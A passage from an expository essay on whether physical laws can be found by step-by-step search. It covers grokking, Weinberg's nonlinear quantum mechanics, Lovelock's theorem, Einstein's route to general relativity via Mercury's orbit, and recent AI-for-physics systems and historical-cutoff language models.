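Once the network fits all the training pairs, its errors on them are too small to change it much. *Weight decay* continues to change it by shrinking every weight slightly at each step, which favours solutions with small weights. Memorising needs more weight for every extra pair, while the rule needs the same amount however many pairs it covers. The rule therefore needs less weight than memorising when there are enough training pairs, but more when there are too few. Minimum description length makes the same trade-off between a formula and its corrections. Weight decay isn't the only possible cause, since some networks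 have grokked without it.

The change is also more gradual than the rise in test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that the parts of the network that carry out the rule grow steadily while accuracy on unseen pairs is still poor. Training can therefore move from memorising to the rule in small steps, following a slope that comes from weight decay rather than from the prediction error.

Vafa and colleagues also used weight decay, though at a weaker setting, and their network didn't learn Newton's law. In modular addition, the alternative to the rule is a memorised table, which grows with the data and fails on every new pair. For orbits, the alternative to Newton's law is a method of fitting ellipses, which doesn't grow with the number of orbits and works on every new orbit of the same kind. Prediction error could favour Newton's method over Kepler's only if the training data included systems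 in which ellipses fail, such as three stars circling one another.

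## Does a theory's rigidity make it harder or easier to find?

Even when two theories predict the same measurements, a physicist can reject one if its mathematics leads to nonsense, such as probabilities that add up to more than 1. Some physicists think that fundamental theories are *rigid*, meaning that almost any small change makes them inconsistent in this way. If so, a correct theory has almost no workable neighbours, which makes it harder to find by small steps. But rigidity would also let a searcher rule out most of the wrong theories without doing an experiment.

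### The claim that nothing can change slightly

The physicist Steven Weinberg made the best-known version of the claim in his book *Dreams of a Final Theory*. He hoped for a final theory that would be "logically isolated", meaning that even slightly different theories would contain logical absurdities (Barnes, 2017, *Testing the Multiverse*). *The Final Theory of Physics* (2017) quotes Weinberg on the beauty "of nothing being changeable, of logical rigidity".

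Vedral proposes a principle of "no minor tweaking", by which the ultimate laws of nature allow no changes. He thinks quantum physics is closer to this ideal than classical physics, but admits he can't measure the difference. To do so, he would have to decide which changes to the two theories are equally large and then compare the damage they cause.

Arkani-Hamed treats rigidity as a practical aid, because it leaves only a few candidates for new laws. His example is the Higgs boson, which theorists expected long before experimenters found it in 2012. Without the Higgs, calculations for collisions between W bosons, which carry the weak force, give probabilities above 1 at high energies.

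That argument showed only that something had to prevent the nonsense. In a 1993 review of Weinberg's book for The New York Review of Books, Roger Penrose notes that Weinberg allowed for one Higgs particle, several, or none, with perhaps an unknown strong force in its place. Penrose himself hoped there would be no Higgs particle. Reasoning had narrowed the possibilities, but physicists still needed an experiment to choose among them.

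### A small term added to quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is *linear*: if two histories of a system obey the theory's basic equation, the Schrödinger equation, then so does their sum. In 1989 Weinberg tried adding a small nonlinear term. According to Physics Today's *Does Quantum Mechanics Have Nonlinear Terms?* (1989), he wanted to encourage high-precision tests of quantum mechanics, and didn't think the theory was in immediate danger.

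*Elements of Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics (I)* (Czachor, 1995) quotes Weinberg's account. Precise experiments found no sign of the extra term, which didn't surprise him, since any real effect might have been too small for the first tests to detect. He was more disappointed that he couldn't combine the new theory with special relativity, and that Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski independently found that it allowed instantaneous signals. He gave up, saying he didn't know how to change quantum mechanics "by a small amount without wrecking it altogether".

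One of Czachor's examples shows how such a signal would work. It uses a particle with spin, where z is the probability of finding the spin up minus the probability of finding it down. In ordinary quantum mechanics, a vertical magnetic field adds an energy proportional to z, and the spin turns about the vertical axis at the same rate whatever the value of z. If the energy is instead proportional to z², the rate is proportional to z, so spins that tilt upwards and spins that tilt downwards turn in opposite directions.

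Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and share many pairs of particles. The two spins in each pair always give opposite results when Alice and Bob measure them along the same axis.

1. To send "0", Alice measures her particles along the vertical axis. Bob's particles then point straight up or straight down, so turning about the vertical doesn't change them. If he measures them along the east–west axis, he gets "east" 50% of the time.
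2. To send "1", she measures along an axis halfway between vertical and north. Half of Bob's particles then point up and north, and the other half down and south.
3. Bob waits for a quarter turn. The first group turns from north to east. The second group turns the opposite way, from south to east.
4. All his particles now lean east, and he gets "east" 85% of the time.

With a hundred pairs, Bob can easily tell 85% from 50%. With the ordinary linear term, both groups would turn the same way, one ending up east and the other west, and he would get 50% in either case. A weaker nonlinear term would make the quarter turn take longer, but Alice and Bob can be far enough apart that light would take even longer to travel between them.

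Polchinski (1991), in *Weinberg's nonlinear quantum mechanics and the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen paradox*, found a way to block these signals. In the example, his approach makes the rate of turning depend on the average of z over all the possibilities for the pair. That average is zero for Bob's particles whatever Alice does, so they don't turn.

But Polchinski showed that blocking the signals leads to another strange kind of communication, between branches of the wave function. After a measurement, the wave function has a branch for each possible result. In ordinary quantum mechanics these branches evolve separately, so an experimenter who sees one result can ignore the others.

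In the modified theory she can't. Suppose she measures a spin that is equally likely to be up or down. If it is down, she makes it horizontal and watches whether it turns. If it is up, she either leaves it alone, so that the average of z over the two branches is ½, or makes it horizontal too, so that the average is 0. In the "down" branch, the spin turns only if she left it alone in the "up" branch, so her result depends on what she did after an outcome she didn't see.

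### How isolated is quantum mechanics?

The trouble extends beyond Weinberg's version. According to Diósi (2016), in *Nonlinear Schrödinger Equation in Foundations*, Gisin proved in 1990 that any deterministic nonlinear Schrödinger equation allows faster-than-light signals. Mielnik (2001), in a comment on Polchinski's paper, argues that the problem affects every theory that allows more kinds of measurable quantity but keeps the usual description of states. Vedral writes that nonlinear terms could also turn several states into one, which might reduce entropy and break the second law of thermodynamics.

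These results depend on assumptions about measurement. For example, *Quantum Formalism with State-Collapse and Superluminal Communication* (Svetlichny, 1997) derives linearity from the ban on faster-than-light signals and the assumption that measurement collapses the state. In the Alice and Bob example, Alice's measurement has to put Bob's particle into a definite state. Helou points out in *Different interpretations of quantum mechanics make different predictions in non-linear quantum mechanics* that interpretations that agree about the linear theory disagree about nonlinear ones, and that some interpretations don't allow signalling even when the theory is nonlinear.

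The word "deterministic" matters too. Some physicists think collapse is a random physical process, and their models add a nonlinear term and random noise together, balanced so that averages over many particles still evolve linearly, which prevents signalling. Someone who tried only the nonlinear term would reject it and might never reach these models. So whether quantum mechanics is isolated depends on the move set, in this case on whether one step can add both the nonlinear term and the noise.

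Penrose expects a future theory to change quantum mechanics in important ways, while Weinberg thought it was the part of present physics most likely to survive. Showing that every small change to quantum mechanics fails wouldn't settle this disagreement, because the correct theory could be very different from it.

### Inconsistent theories can fit the data

A theory's rigidity may not affect the error surface. If Weinberg's extra term is weak enough, his theory fits every measurement as well as quantum mechanics does. A program that scored theories only by their fit would score the two equally, and could pass through theories like Weinberg's on its way to a better one. A rigid theory is isolated only when the search also rejects inconsistent theories.

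Physicists don't always reject inconsistent theories at once. Enrico Fermi's 1930s theory of the weak force gives probabilities above 1 at high energies, but physicists used it for decades because it worked well at the energies they could reach. The calculation also showed them roughly the energy at which the theory had to fail. Adding W bosons moved the problem to higher energies, and adding the Higgs boson removed it. Here inconsistency worked like a loss that gives partial credit, and theorists improved the theory in steps.

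A searcher can discard a clearly inconsistent theory without collecting any data. A test that eliminates all but one candidate in a million provides about 20 bits of information, as much as two of the three-digit measurements considered earlier. The program of Durasevic and colleagues used a simple form of consistency testing by never considering formulas with the wrong units.

Rigidity can also reduce the evidence needed to accept a theory. Barnes argues that a theory with many similar variants should start with a lower prior probability. If a thousand equally plausible variants split the prior probability that a single theory without variants would get, each starts with a thousandth of it, and the correct one needs about ten more bits of evidence.

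### Lovelock's theorem

General relativity provides a good example of eliminating candidates by reasoning. Einstein's equation equates a description of the curvature of spacetime with a description of the energy and momentum of matter. Suppose a theorist knows the matter side and wants to find the curvature side.

The basic quantity is the *metric*, written g, which gives the distances and times between neighbouring points. In four dimensions it consists of ten numbers at each point, with 40 first derivatives (how fast each number changes in each direction) and 100 second derivatives (how fast those rates change). The curvature side could be any combination of these 150 quantities that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, so there are infinitely many candidates.

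One condition removes nearly all of them. Energy and momentum can't appear from nowhere or vanish, so the matter side has zero *divergence*, which roughly means no net flow out of any point. The curvature side must therefore have zero divergence too. In the simplest case, where second derivatives appear only in proportion, the candidates are

a × Ric + b × R × g + Λ × g.

Here Ric is the Ricci tensor, a standard measure of curvature, and R is a single number calculated from it. The constants a, b and Λ are unknown. The divergence of Ric is always half the gradient of R, the divergence of R × g is the whole gradient, and the divergence of g is zero. The total is zero in every spacetime only if a/2 + b = 0, which leaves

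a × (Ric − ½ R × g) + Λ × g.

The part in brackets is the Einstein tensor. Mathematicians had known this simple case since the early years of the theory. The harder question was whether some more complicated combination, such as one with squares of the curvature, could also work.

Lovelock (1971), in *The Einstein Tensor and Its Generalizations*, proved that in four dimensions, every symmetric tensor that has zero divergence and depends only on the metric and its first two derivatives is a sum of constant multiples of the Einstein tensor and the metric. Lovelock (1972) then showed that the result holds even without the symmetry condition.

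The search is easy from there. The strength of gravity in everyday conditions fixes a, and the expansion of the universe fixes the cosmological constant, Λ. The loss changes smoothly with both constants, as it did with the constant in the stone formula, so small steps can find them. The theorem does not help with the earlier decision to describe gravity by a metric.

### What happens without one of the assumptions

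Wikipedia's *Lovelock's theorem* lists five ways to get a different theory of gravity, each of which gives up something the theorem relies on.

| Assumption given up | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| The metric alone describes gravity | Theories with an extra field |
| Spacetime has four dimensions | In five dimensions or more, terms with squares of the curvature |
| No derivatives beyond the second | Terms with fourth or higher derivatives |
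| Gravity at a point depends only on conditions there | Equations that include conditions elsewhere |
| The equations come from an *action*, a single quantity that determines the motion | Gravity as a by-product of something deeper |

The Brans–Dicke theory of 1961 is an example of the first kind. It adds a field that lets the strength of gravity vary from place to place, and a constant ω that controls how much the field matters. In this theory, the Sun bends starlight by (3 + 2ω)/(4 + 2ω) times Einstein's value. The bending is 7% too small with ω = 5, 1% too small with ω = 50, and 0.1% too small with ω = 500.

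In this family, general relativity has consistent neighbours that are nearly right, and improving the fit leads straight towards it. Measurements now require ω to be more than about 40,000. But Robert Dicke and Carl Brans built their theory by modifying Einstein's, so nobody starting from Newton's theory could have followed this route.

Weinberg himself thought that general relativity has close neighbours of another kind. In *Physics and History* (1998), he calls the theory "almost" inevitable, because Einstein assumed without a deep reason that the equations contain no derivatives beyond the second. He explains that higher derivatives hardly matter at large distances. If they become important at a length ℓ, their effect at a distance r is typically smaller by a factor of about (ℓ/r)². If ℓ is the size of an atomic nucleus and r is the size of the Earth's orbit, this factor is about 10⁻⁵²,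 which makes the effect far too small to measure.

He therefore regarded general relativity as an approximation to a deeper theory, and criticised physicists who still expected Einstein's exact equations to hold at very short distances. If he is right, they mistook one member of a family of theories for the only possible theory.

A theorist can also replace an assumption instead of dropping it. *A Simple Proof of the Uniqueness of the Einstein Field Equation* (Curiel, 2016) requires the curvature side of the equation to have the same physical units as energy and momentum. The proof then works in any number of dimensions, and the units requirement implies the limit to second derivatives. Each extra derivative brings in a factor of 1/length, so terms with more derivatives would need a new constant to correct their units. A theorist willing to add such a constant can still avoid the conclusion.

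### Gravity from a particle of spin 2

Particle physicists can also reach general relativity without starting from curved spacetime. In quantum theory, particles carry forces, and a particle's *spin* describes how it behaves when rotated. A particle of spin 2 looks the same after half a turn. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Laws of Physics Are Inevitable* (2019) reports that Weinberg showed in 1964 that the existence of a massless particle of spin 2, called the *graviton*, leads to general relativity.

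Suppose two particles with momenta p₁ and p₂ collide and leave with momenta p₁′ and p₂′. Let κ₁ and κ₂ be the strengths of their interactions with gravitons.

1. The mathematical description of a massless spin-2 particle contains a redundant part, which must not affect any prediction. For collisions that emit a graviton of very low energy, this requires κ₁p₁ + κ₂p₂ = κ₁p₁′ + κ₂p₂′.
2. Momentum is also conserved, so p₁ + p₂ = p₁′ + p₂′.
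3. Multiplying the second equation by κ₂ and subtracting it from the first gives (κ₁ − κ₂)(p₁ − p₁′) = 0.
4. The collision changes the first particle's momentum, so κ₁ must equal κ₂.

Gravity therefore acts on every kind of particle with the same strength, which is why heavy and light stones fall together. Einstein assumed this *equivalence principle*, but here it is a result. Gravitons also have energy, so they must act on one another. A consistent treatment of that effect leads to general relativity at large distances, though the higher-derivative terms that Weinberg discussed remain possible.

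The same reasoning explains why we don't see forces carried by particles of higher spin. For spin 3, collisions would have to conserve a sum that includes the squares of the energies. If two identical particles collide with energies 1 and 3 and leave with energies 2 and 2, the total energy is still 4, but the sum of the squares falls from 10 to 8. The strength of the interaction must therefore be zero.

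Weinberg wasn't the first to use this approach. Readers of Peter Woit's blog post *Are Physical Laws Inevitable?* (2019) point to earlier work by Markus Fierz, Wolfgang Pauli, Richard Feynman and Walter Thirring. One reader adds that Weinberg's argument was more general because it didn't start from a particular choice of field equations.

### How much freedom is left?

In the Quanta article, the physicist Daniel Baumann says there is "just no freedom" in the laws of physics we have. Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, calls this nonsense. He also rejects the article's original subheading, which claimed that physicists had rederived the four known forces.

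His main objection concerns the three forces other than gravity. These depend on *internal symmetries*, which relate kinds of particle to one another rather than places and times. In 1967, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved that, under standard assumptions, these symmetries can't mix with the symmetries of spacetime. So the spacetime symmetries that constrain gravitons can't determine the other forces. For example, the strong force has eight kinds of gluon, but theories with three or fifteen kinds also pass the consistency tests. Physicists know of no principle that singles out the Standard Model, their current theory of these three forces.

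Natalie Wolchover, who wrote the article, replied to Woit that the headline was overblown but that the text did describe where freedom remains. Consistency puts much weaker constraints on spin-0 particles, such as the Higgs boson, and on the spin-½ particles that make up matter. Penrose counts at least seventeen numbers in the Standard Model that the theory does not determine. Physicists have to measure them, so the theory falls well short of Weinberg's ideal.

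The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder makes a more general objection in *Why the laws of nature are not inevitable* (2019). She argues that anything derived from axioms is only as inevitable as the axioms, and that infinitely many consistent sets of axioms don't describe our universe. Physicists choose among consistent sets by checking their predictions against observations. In her view, physicists who call a law inevitable are only reporting that they haven't found a better explanation.

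*The Final Theory of Physics* takes this objection further, arguing that if a final theory had to be true, leaving nothing to settle by observation, its premises would have to be trivial and it would resemble pure mathematics. Weinberg's hope therefore seems too strong if it means that logic alone could determine the laws. The weaker claim, that a few well-tested principles leave very few options, survives these objections for gravity.

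### Searching for axioms instead of equations

As Hossenfelder's point suggests, the search has largely just moved from equations to axioms, but axioms can be easier to search for.

Correct axioms help even when the list is incomplete. A theorist who knows all of Lovelock's assumptions except the limit on derivatives is left with a large family of theories, but it still includes general relativity. Each further correct assumption shrinks the family without removing the right theory. This is progress, whereas in the parity problem getting two of the three switches right scores no better than getting none right. But a wrong axiom removes the right theory, and the theorist may notice only when none of the remaining theories fits the data.

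Another advantage is that scientists can test many axioms separately before they have the final equation, so evidence for a theory can build up one principle at a time. For example, they could check that different materials fall at the same rate, or that energy is conserved, without knowing anything about curved spacetime.

But someone still has to think of the principles, much as the user of a sparse-regression program has to list the right terms. The limit on derivatives looks like an unimportant technicality, yet the theorem fails without it. Trying out axioms is also slow. Twenty possible principles give about a million combinations, fewer than the number of formulas with five operations. But a computer can score a formula in a microsecond, while working out everything that a set of axioms allows may take a mathematician years.

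Weinberg believed that the final theory was isolated, but he in effect described physicists as searching locally, guided by taste as well as data. In a passage that Penrose quotes, he compares them to hounds rather than hawks, good at "sniffing around on the ground" for traces of beauty but unable to see the whole path.

The main uniqueness results for gravity also came long after the theory. Weinberg's argument came 49 years after Einstein found the equations, and Lovelock's theorem came 56 years after. These results show that Einstein would have had little choice of equations if he had known the right assumptions from the start, but he had to find the assumptions and the equations together.

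## Did any error signal lead Einstein to general relativity?

Supporters of the search-space argument often cite general relativity, because Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity when it fitted almost every measurement. Astronomers did know of one clear error, in its prediction of Mercury's orbit. That error played a larger part in Einstein's search than the argument implies, but someone trying only to reduce it would have ended up with a slightly altered version of Newton's law.

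### Repairing Newton's law with one number

Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so the point where the planet comes closest to the sun moves forward. The pull of the other planets explains most of this motion but leaves about 43 arcseconds a century unexplained (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In a century Mercury goes round the sun 415 times, which is 540 million arcseconds of motion, so the error was less than one part in ten million.

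In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity weakens with distance slightly faster than Newton thought, as 1/r^(2+d) instead of 1/r², for some tiny d. A planet swings toward and away from the Sun as it orbits. Under Newton's law each full swing takes one revolution, so the planet's closest point to the Sun stays fixed. Under Hall's law each swing takes 1/√(1 − d) revolutions, or about 1 + d/2, so the closest point moves forward by about d/2 of a turn, or πd radians, in each revolution.

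Dividing Mercury's 43 arcseconds by 415 revolutions gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per revolution. Dividing that by π gives d = 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, so the exponent is 2.00000016.

Gradient descent would easily find this value of d. If the loss is the squared error in Mercury's advance, it is 1,849 for Newton's law and falls smoothly to 0 as d rises to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷. Simon Newcomb, a leading expert on planetary motion, provisionally adopted Hall's law in 1895.

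Under the law, every orbit turns by the same angle per revolution, so the law predicts an extra advance for other bodies too. The table compares its predictions, in arcseconds per century, with those of general relativity.

| Orbit | Revolutions per century | Hall's law | General relativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 415 | 43 | 43 |
| Venus | 163 | 17 | 8.6 |
| Earth | 100 | 10 | 3.8 |
| Moon, round the Earth | 1,337 | 139 | 2 |

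The moon provided the best test because it completes so many revolutions. But the sun's pull turns the moon's orbit by about 15 million arcseconds a century. Astronomers had to calculate this effect to better than one part in 100,000 to notice another 139 arcseconds. Ernest Brown's theory of the moon's motion was accurate enough, and by 1903 it had ruled out Hall's value of d. A program that included the moon in its data would have moved d back towards 0, and Mercury's error would have returned.

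Another small repair passes both tests. Suppose the force on a planet, per unit of its mass, is

(GM / r²) × (1 + 6GM / (c²r)),

where M is the mass of the central body and c is the speed of light. At Mercury's distance the extra term adds only 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ of the force. This law turns each planet's orbit by the same amount as general relativity does, and adds less than 0.1 arcseconds a century to the moon's motion. In 1898 the German schoolteacher Paul Gerber had even published a formula for the planets' advance that is identical to Einstein's. He derived it, unconvincingly, from a modified law of force.

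All of these near misses describe a force in flat space, and improving them further would have given no reason to abandon flat space. The repaired law above wrongly predicts that starlight passing the edge of the sun bends by about 0.87 arcseconds, half of Einstein's value, but astronomers first measured that bending in 1919. So in the data available before 1915, the error surface was deceptive, because reducing Mercury's error led towards better versions of the wrong theory.

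Hall also had to choose d to match Mercury. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) points out that Einstein's theory gave the 43 arcseconds with nothing adjusted to fit.

### Starting from a contradiction

Einstein began with a conflict between two theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance. But under special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, no influence can travel faster than light.

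In 1907, while writing a review of special relativity, Einstein tried to make gravity consistent with it. He realised that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity, because everything nearby falls at the same rate. He concluded that, over a small region, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. By 1912 he had used this equivalence principle to argue that gravity bends light and slows clocks.

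Einstein also hoped that a relativistic theory of gravity would account for the unexplained motion of Mercury's orbit, as he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht in December 1907.

In 1912 Einstein saw that he needed the mathematics of curved spaces, and he asked the mathematician Marcel Grossmann for help. Zahavy lists seven requirements they wanted the theory to meet. For example, the energy of a gravitational field also had to produce gravity, and the theory had to reduce to Newton's when gravity was weak and unchanging and bodies moved slowly.

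### The right tensor, rejected by mistake

Einstein's Zurich notebook contains nearly the final equations. The historian John Norton says in Quanta Magazine's *How Einstein Lost His Bearings, and With Them, General Relativity* that this should have been the final theory. Grossmann had found the Ricci tensor, from which the correct equations are built, but he and Einstein decided it contradicted Newton's law for weak gravity.

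The mistake came from an assumption about space. In Newton's theory, the sun's gravitational potential is −1/r in suitable units. In empty space, the potential's second derivatives in three perpendicular directions must add up to zero. They do, because the second derivative along the line to the sun is −2/r³ and the two across it are 1/r³ each.

Einstein assumed that weak, unchanging gravity affects only the time part of the metric and leaves space flat. In that case, the Ricci tensor can be zero only if each of the three derivatives is zero. That would rule out any field that weakens with distance, including the sun's, so the tensor seemed wrong.

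Space around the sun is slightly curved, and its curvature adds terms that cancel each of the three derivatives. Einstein could have given up flat space without losing Newton's law, because the curvature of space barely affects a slow planet. Its effect is about v²/c² times that of the time part, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ times for Mercury.

Einstein and Grossmann had a nearly correct candidate and judged it by a test with a hidden fault. The equation-finding programs that Wang and colleagues studied can make a similar mistake by discarding a formula of the right form because they fitted its constants badly.

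Einstein then gave up *general covariance*, the requirement that the equations hold in every coordinate system. He later argued that no acceptable theory could have this property, because it would violate cause and effect. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a replacement theory, known as the *Entwurf* (German for "draft").

### Comparing the candidates on Mercury

Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated in 1913 that the Entwurf theory gave Mercury's perihelion an extra advance of 18 arcseconds a century instead of the observed 43. Einstein didn't publish the result, and he kept the theory for two more years.

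The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had meanwhile found another way to reconcile gravity with special relativity. His theory describes gravity with a single number at each point, while Einstein's uses ten. The table compares the four theories' predictions in arcseconds.

| Theory | Mercury's extra advance per century | Squared error | Bending of starlight at the sun's edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's, if light falls like matter | 0 | 1,849 | 0.87 |
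| Nordström's, 1913 | −7 | 2,500 | 0 |
| Entwurf, 1913 | 18 | 625 | 0.87 |
| General relativity, 1915 | 43 | 0 | 1.75 |

Nordström's theory removed the conflict with special relativity but fitted Mercury's orbit worse than Newton's theory did, while the Entwurf theory fitted it better. So Mercury's orbit could help a theorist choose among theories that already respected special relativity, even though it hadn't led anyone to them. The loss also fell as Einstein moved from Newton's theory (1,849) to the Entwurf theory (625) to general relativity (0), but he wasn't using it as a guide. If he had been, the Entwurf theory's remaining error of 25 arcseconds would have worried him more.

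### November 1915

Einstein gave up the Entwurf theory in the autumn of 1915 and explained why in a letter to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld that November. The theory gave the wrong advance for Mercury's perihelion. Its equations also failed for a rotating observer, although he had believed they treated the effects of rotation as a kind of gravity. And his proof of late 1914 that no other equations were possible was flawed.

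He returned to general covariance and to the tensor he had rejected. He knew that the mathematician David Hilbert was working on the same problem, and he presented a new paper in Berlin on each of four Thursdays. The paper of 11 November set the Ricci tensor equal to a constant times the energy and momentum of matter. On 18 November he announced that his equations gave Mercury 43 arcseconds. The calculation also showed him that space around the sun isn't flat, even when gravity is weak. This removed the old objection.

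The equations were still wrong. On 25 November Einstein changed the curvature side from Ric to Ric − ½ R × g, the combination that Lovelock later proved to be almost the only one possible. He could not have learned to do this from Mercury's orbit, because both versions predict exactly the same one. The planet moves through empty space, where the matter side is zero and both versions reduce to Ric = 0. The versions differ inside matter, where the earlier one conserved energy only if matter had a special property that Einstein had to assume. With the extra term, he no longer needed that assumption.

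The table shows what prompted each turn in the search.

| When | What Einstein did | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 1907 | Treated gravity as equivalent to acceleration | The conflict with special relativity, and the fact that all bodies fall at the same rate |
| 1912–13 | Rejected the Ricci tensor | A false assumption about weak gravity |
| 1913–15 | Kept the Entwurf theory despite Mercury | An argument that general covariance was impossible |
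| Autumn 1915 | Gave up the Entwurf theory | Rotation, the flawed proof and Mercury |
| 18 November 1915 | Gained confidence in the new equations | The correct advance for Mercury |
| 25 November 1915 | Added the last term | Conservation of energy |

Measurements influenced the beginning and end of Einstein's search. In between, conflicts among his own requirements mostly guided him, and he was mistaken in thinking that one of those conflicts existed.

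### Was there really no gradient?

Zahavy claims that no gradient led away from Newton's theory because the theory's loss was near zero, but that depends on how a program measures the loss. The error in Mercury's predicted motion was tiny as a share of the planet's total motion but large compared with the uncertainty of the measurements. In his paper of 18 November, Einstein gave the astronomers' figure for the discrepancy as 45 arcseconds, plus or minus 5. If 5 is the typical error, Newton's prediction was off by nine times that amount. In the description-length score that Bartlett and colleagues use, removing such an error shortens the description by about 40 nats (9²/2), much more than one extra constant usually adds.

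That score would therefore have given good reason to change Newton's law, and a program using it would probably have made the same change as Hall. Like Zahavy's own example of the undiscovered planet, this supports the version of the search-space argument in which the gradient is deceptive better than it supports the claim that there was no gradient.

His wider argument divides scientific reasoning into three kinds. *Induction* finds patterns in data, *deduction* works out what follows from given premises, and *abduction* invents a premise that would explain something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models are good at the first two but lack what Einstein needed for the third. In his view, Einstein reached the equivalence principle by imagining the sensation of falling, while a language model has only text. He suggests giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, for instance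 by cutting a lift's cable and seeing what happens inside.

The equivalence principle had experimental support. By Einstein's time, experimenters had shown to about one part in a billion that different materials fall at the same rate. Newton's theory agrees with this result only because it assumes that a body's gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls it, always equals its inertial mass, which determines how hard it is to accelerate. The theory doesn't explain why the two are equal.

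The predictions are already correct, so a program that uses only the loss would ignore this coincidence. It might detect the coincidence if it also searched for unexplained equalities among a theory's assumptions. But detecting it is much easier than turning it into a theory of curved spacetime, and physicists had known about it for over two centuries.

Zahavy concedes that an AI could plausibly spot the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the constant speed of light, and that a language model given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. He also thinks current systems could in theory find mistakes like the one about weak gravity by trying different subsets of the axioms. That search would be small, since seven requirements have only 128 subsets. These concessions leave the equivalence principle, and perhaps the other concepts on the list,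 as what a model can't supply.

Evidence from 2026 supports him on deduction. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a leading expert almost a day. The problems required known methods, not new principles. The one Astra failed, as did all the other models, was ambiguously worded and involved recovering a differential equation from a curve.

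His claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of abduction has less support, because he reports no experiment on it. Aguilar and Aguirre (2025), in *How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?*, offer some evidence that conceptual leaps can follow rules. They reconstructed how Einstein reached the idea that time depends on the observer, then had a computer reproduce the steps by searching for a program. The key step is to swap an assumption with a conclusion. Physicists had assumed that time is the same for everyone, which implies that a moving observer should measure a different speed of light. Einstein instead assumed that the speed of light is constant and concluded that time varies. But Aguilar and Aguirre already knew Einstein's conclusion when they wrote their rules, so the result doesn't show that a program would choose the right assumption to swap.

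### Using contradictions as a loss

A contradiction can guide a search even when the data can't. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a program that puts forward temporary axioms, works out their consequences, and revises the axioms when it finds a contradiction. The paper compares these contradictions to a loss signal.

Einstein's search shows both how this could work and where it could fail. The Entwurf equations failed for a rotating observer, and this real contradiction helped to send him back to the right approach. But he also wrongly believed that the Ricci tensor conflicted with Newton's law, which delayed him by more than two years. A computer algebra program could have calculated the tensor in seconds, but it would have given the same answer if he had entered flat space as an assumption. To find the mistake, the program would have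 had to list flat space among its assumptions and try dropping it.

A contradiction between theories also doesn't determine which new theory is correct. Newton's gravity conflicted with special relativity, so something had to change, but both Nordström's theory and the Entwurf theory removed the conflict. A loss that measured only contradictions would have counted Nordström's theory as a success because it was consistent, even though Mercury's orbit was strong evidence against it.

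### Is AI in physics moving away from theories?

Shalyt and colleagues worry more about the direction of the whole field. They say physics moved from prediction without laws, as in ancient calendars that forecast eclipses, to formulas that fit data, such as Kepler's laws, and then to theories derived from principles. They think the most visible work in AI has gone the other way. Early programs such as BACON, Eureqa and SINDy produced equations, but the better-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for the shapes of proteins and GraphCast for the weather, make excellent predictions without giving any law.

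They admit that this is a rough trend that reflects what researchers have chosen to build. It also depends on which systems we count. The formula for gluons that a language model proposed in February 2026 is an explicit equation, and newer than AlphaFold or GraphCast. Shalyt and colleagues mention such results, and place them in the middle of three categories:

- new solutions, predictions and devices
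- new equations and laws
- new principles or mathematical frameworks, such as general relativity.

They say that no AI has yet made a discovery of the third kind. They doubt that the reason is a lack of creativity, since a large search produces plenty of new ideas. It is harder to judge which ideas deserve years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they judge this, so models have little text to learn it from. Models also learn to give answers that most experts would accept, but a revolutionary idea looks wrong to most experts at first.

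*EurekaBench* (2026) supports part of their case. It asks AI agents to run long series of experiments and propose a mechanism that explains the results, for example in the flow of ice shelves. The agents predicted the data more accurately than human scientists but were much worse at drawing scientific insights from their mechanisms. *EurekaBench* reports that the agents often concentrated too much on predictive accuracy, which is also how a searcher would settle for Hall's law.

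Shalyt and colleagues overstate the contrast with Einstein, though, when they write that he built general relativity from abstract principles and "only then sought empirical verification". He had hoped to explain the anomaly in Mercury's orbit since 1907. He tested the Entwurf theory against it in 1913, and he gave the theory's failure to match it as one of his reasons for abandoning the theory.

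### Testing models that have never read about relativity

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text up to 1911 to see whether it can discover general relativity. Several groups have since built language models from historical text.

| Model | Constants | Last year of text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 1900 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 1913 |
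| Talkie | 13 billion | 1930 |

The cutoff year matters a great deal. Talkie is no use for this test because its text includes fifteen years of writing about general relativity, although its developers, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, cite Hassabis's question as a goal for such models. GPT-1900 would have to discover special relativity first. Even the proposed cutoff of 1911 is generous, since Einstein had published the equivalence principle in 1907, along with the conclusion that gravity bends light. A model trained on his papers would already have the idea that Zahavy considers the main obstacle, so the test would mostly measure whether it could work out what came after. Testing whether a model can reach that idea itself would take a cutoff of 1906.

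Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is difficult. Talkie's developers used a program to filter out later text, but The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the model still learned about the Second World War and the United Nations. Later editions of old books contain new prefaces and footnotes, and library catalogues give wrong dates. Hugging Face's *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says that the standard GPT-1900 was also trained on some text from after 1900, and describes a separate version trained only on earlier text. Einstein's final equation is short enough that a single leaked footnote could contain it and invalidate the test.

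The models are also weak by current standards. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures the average number of bits a model uses to encode each byte of text, so a lower number means better prediction. TypewriterLM uses 1.24 bits for text from before its cutoff and 1.60 for later text. Llama 3.1, an ordinary model of similar size with a 2023 cutoff, uses 0.86 for text from before then. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough.

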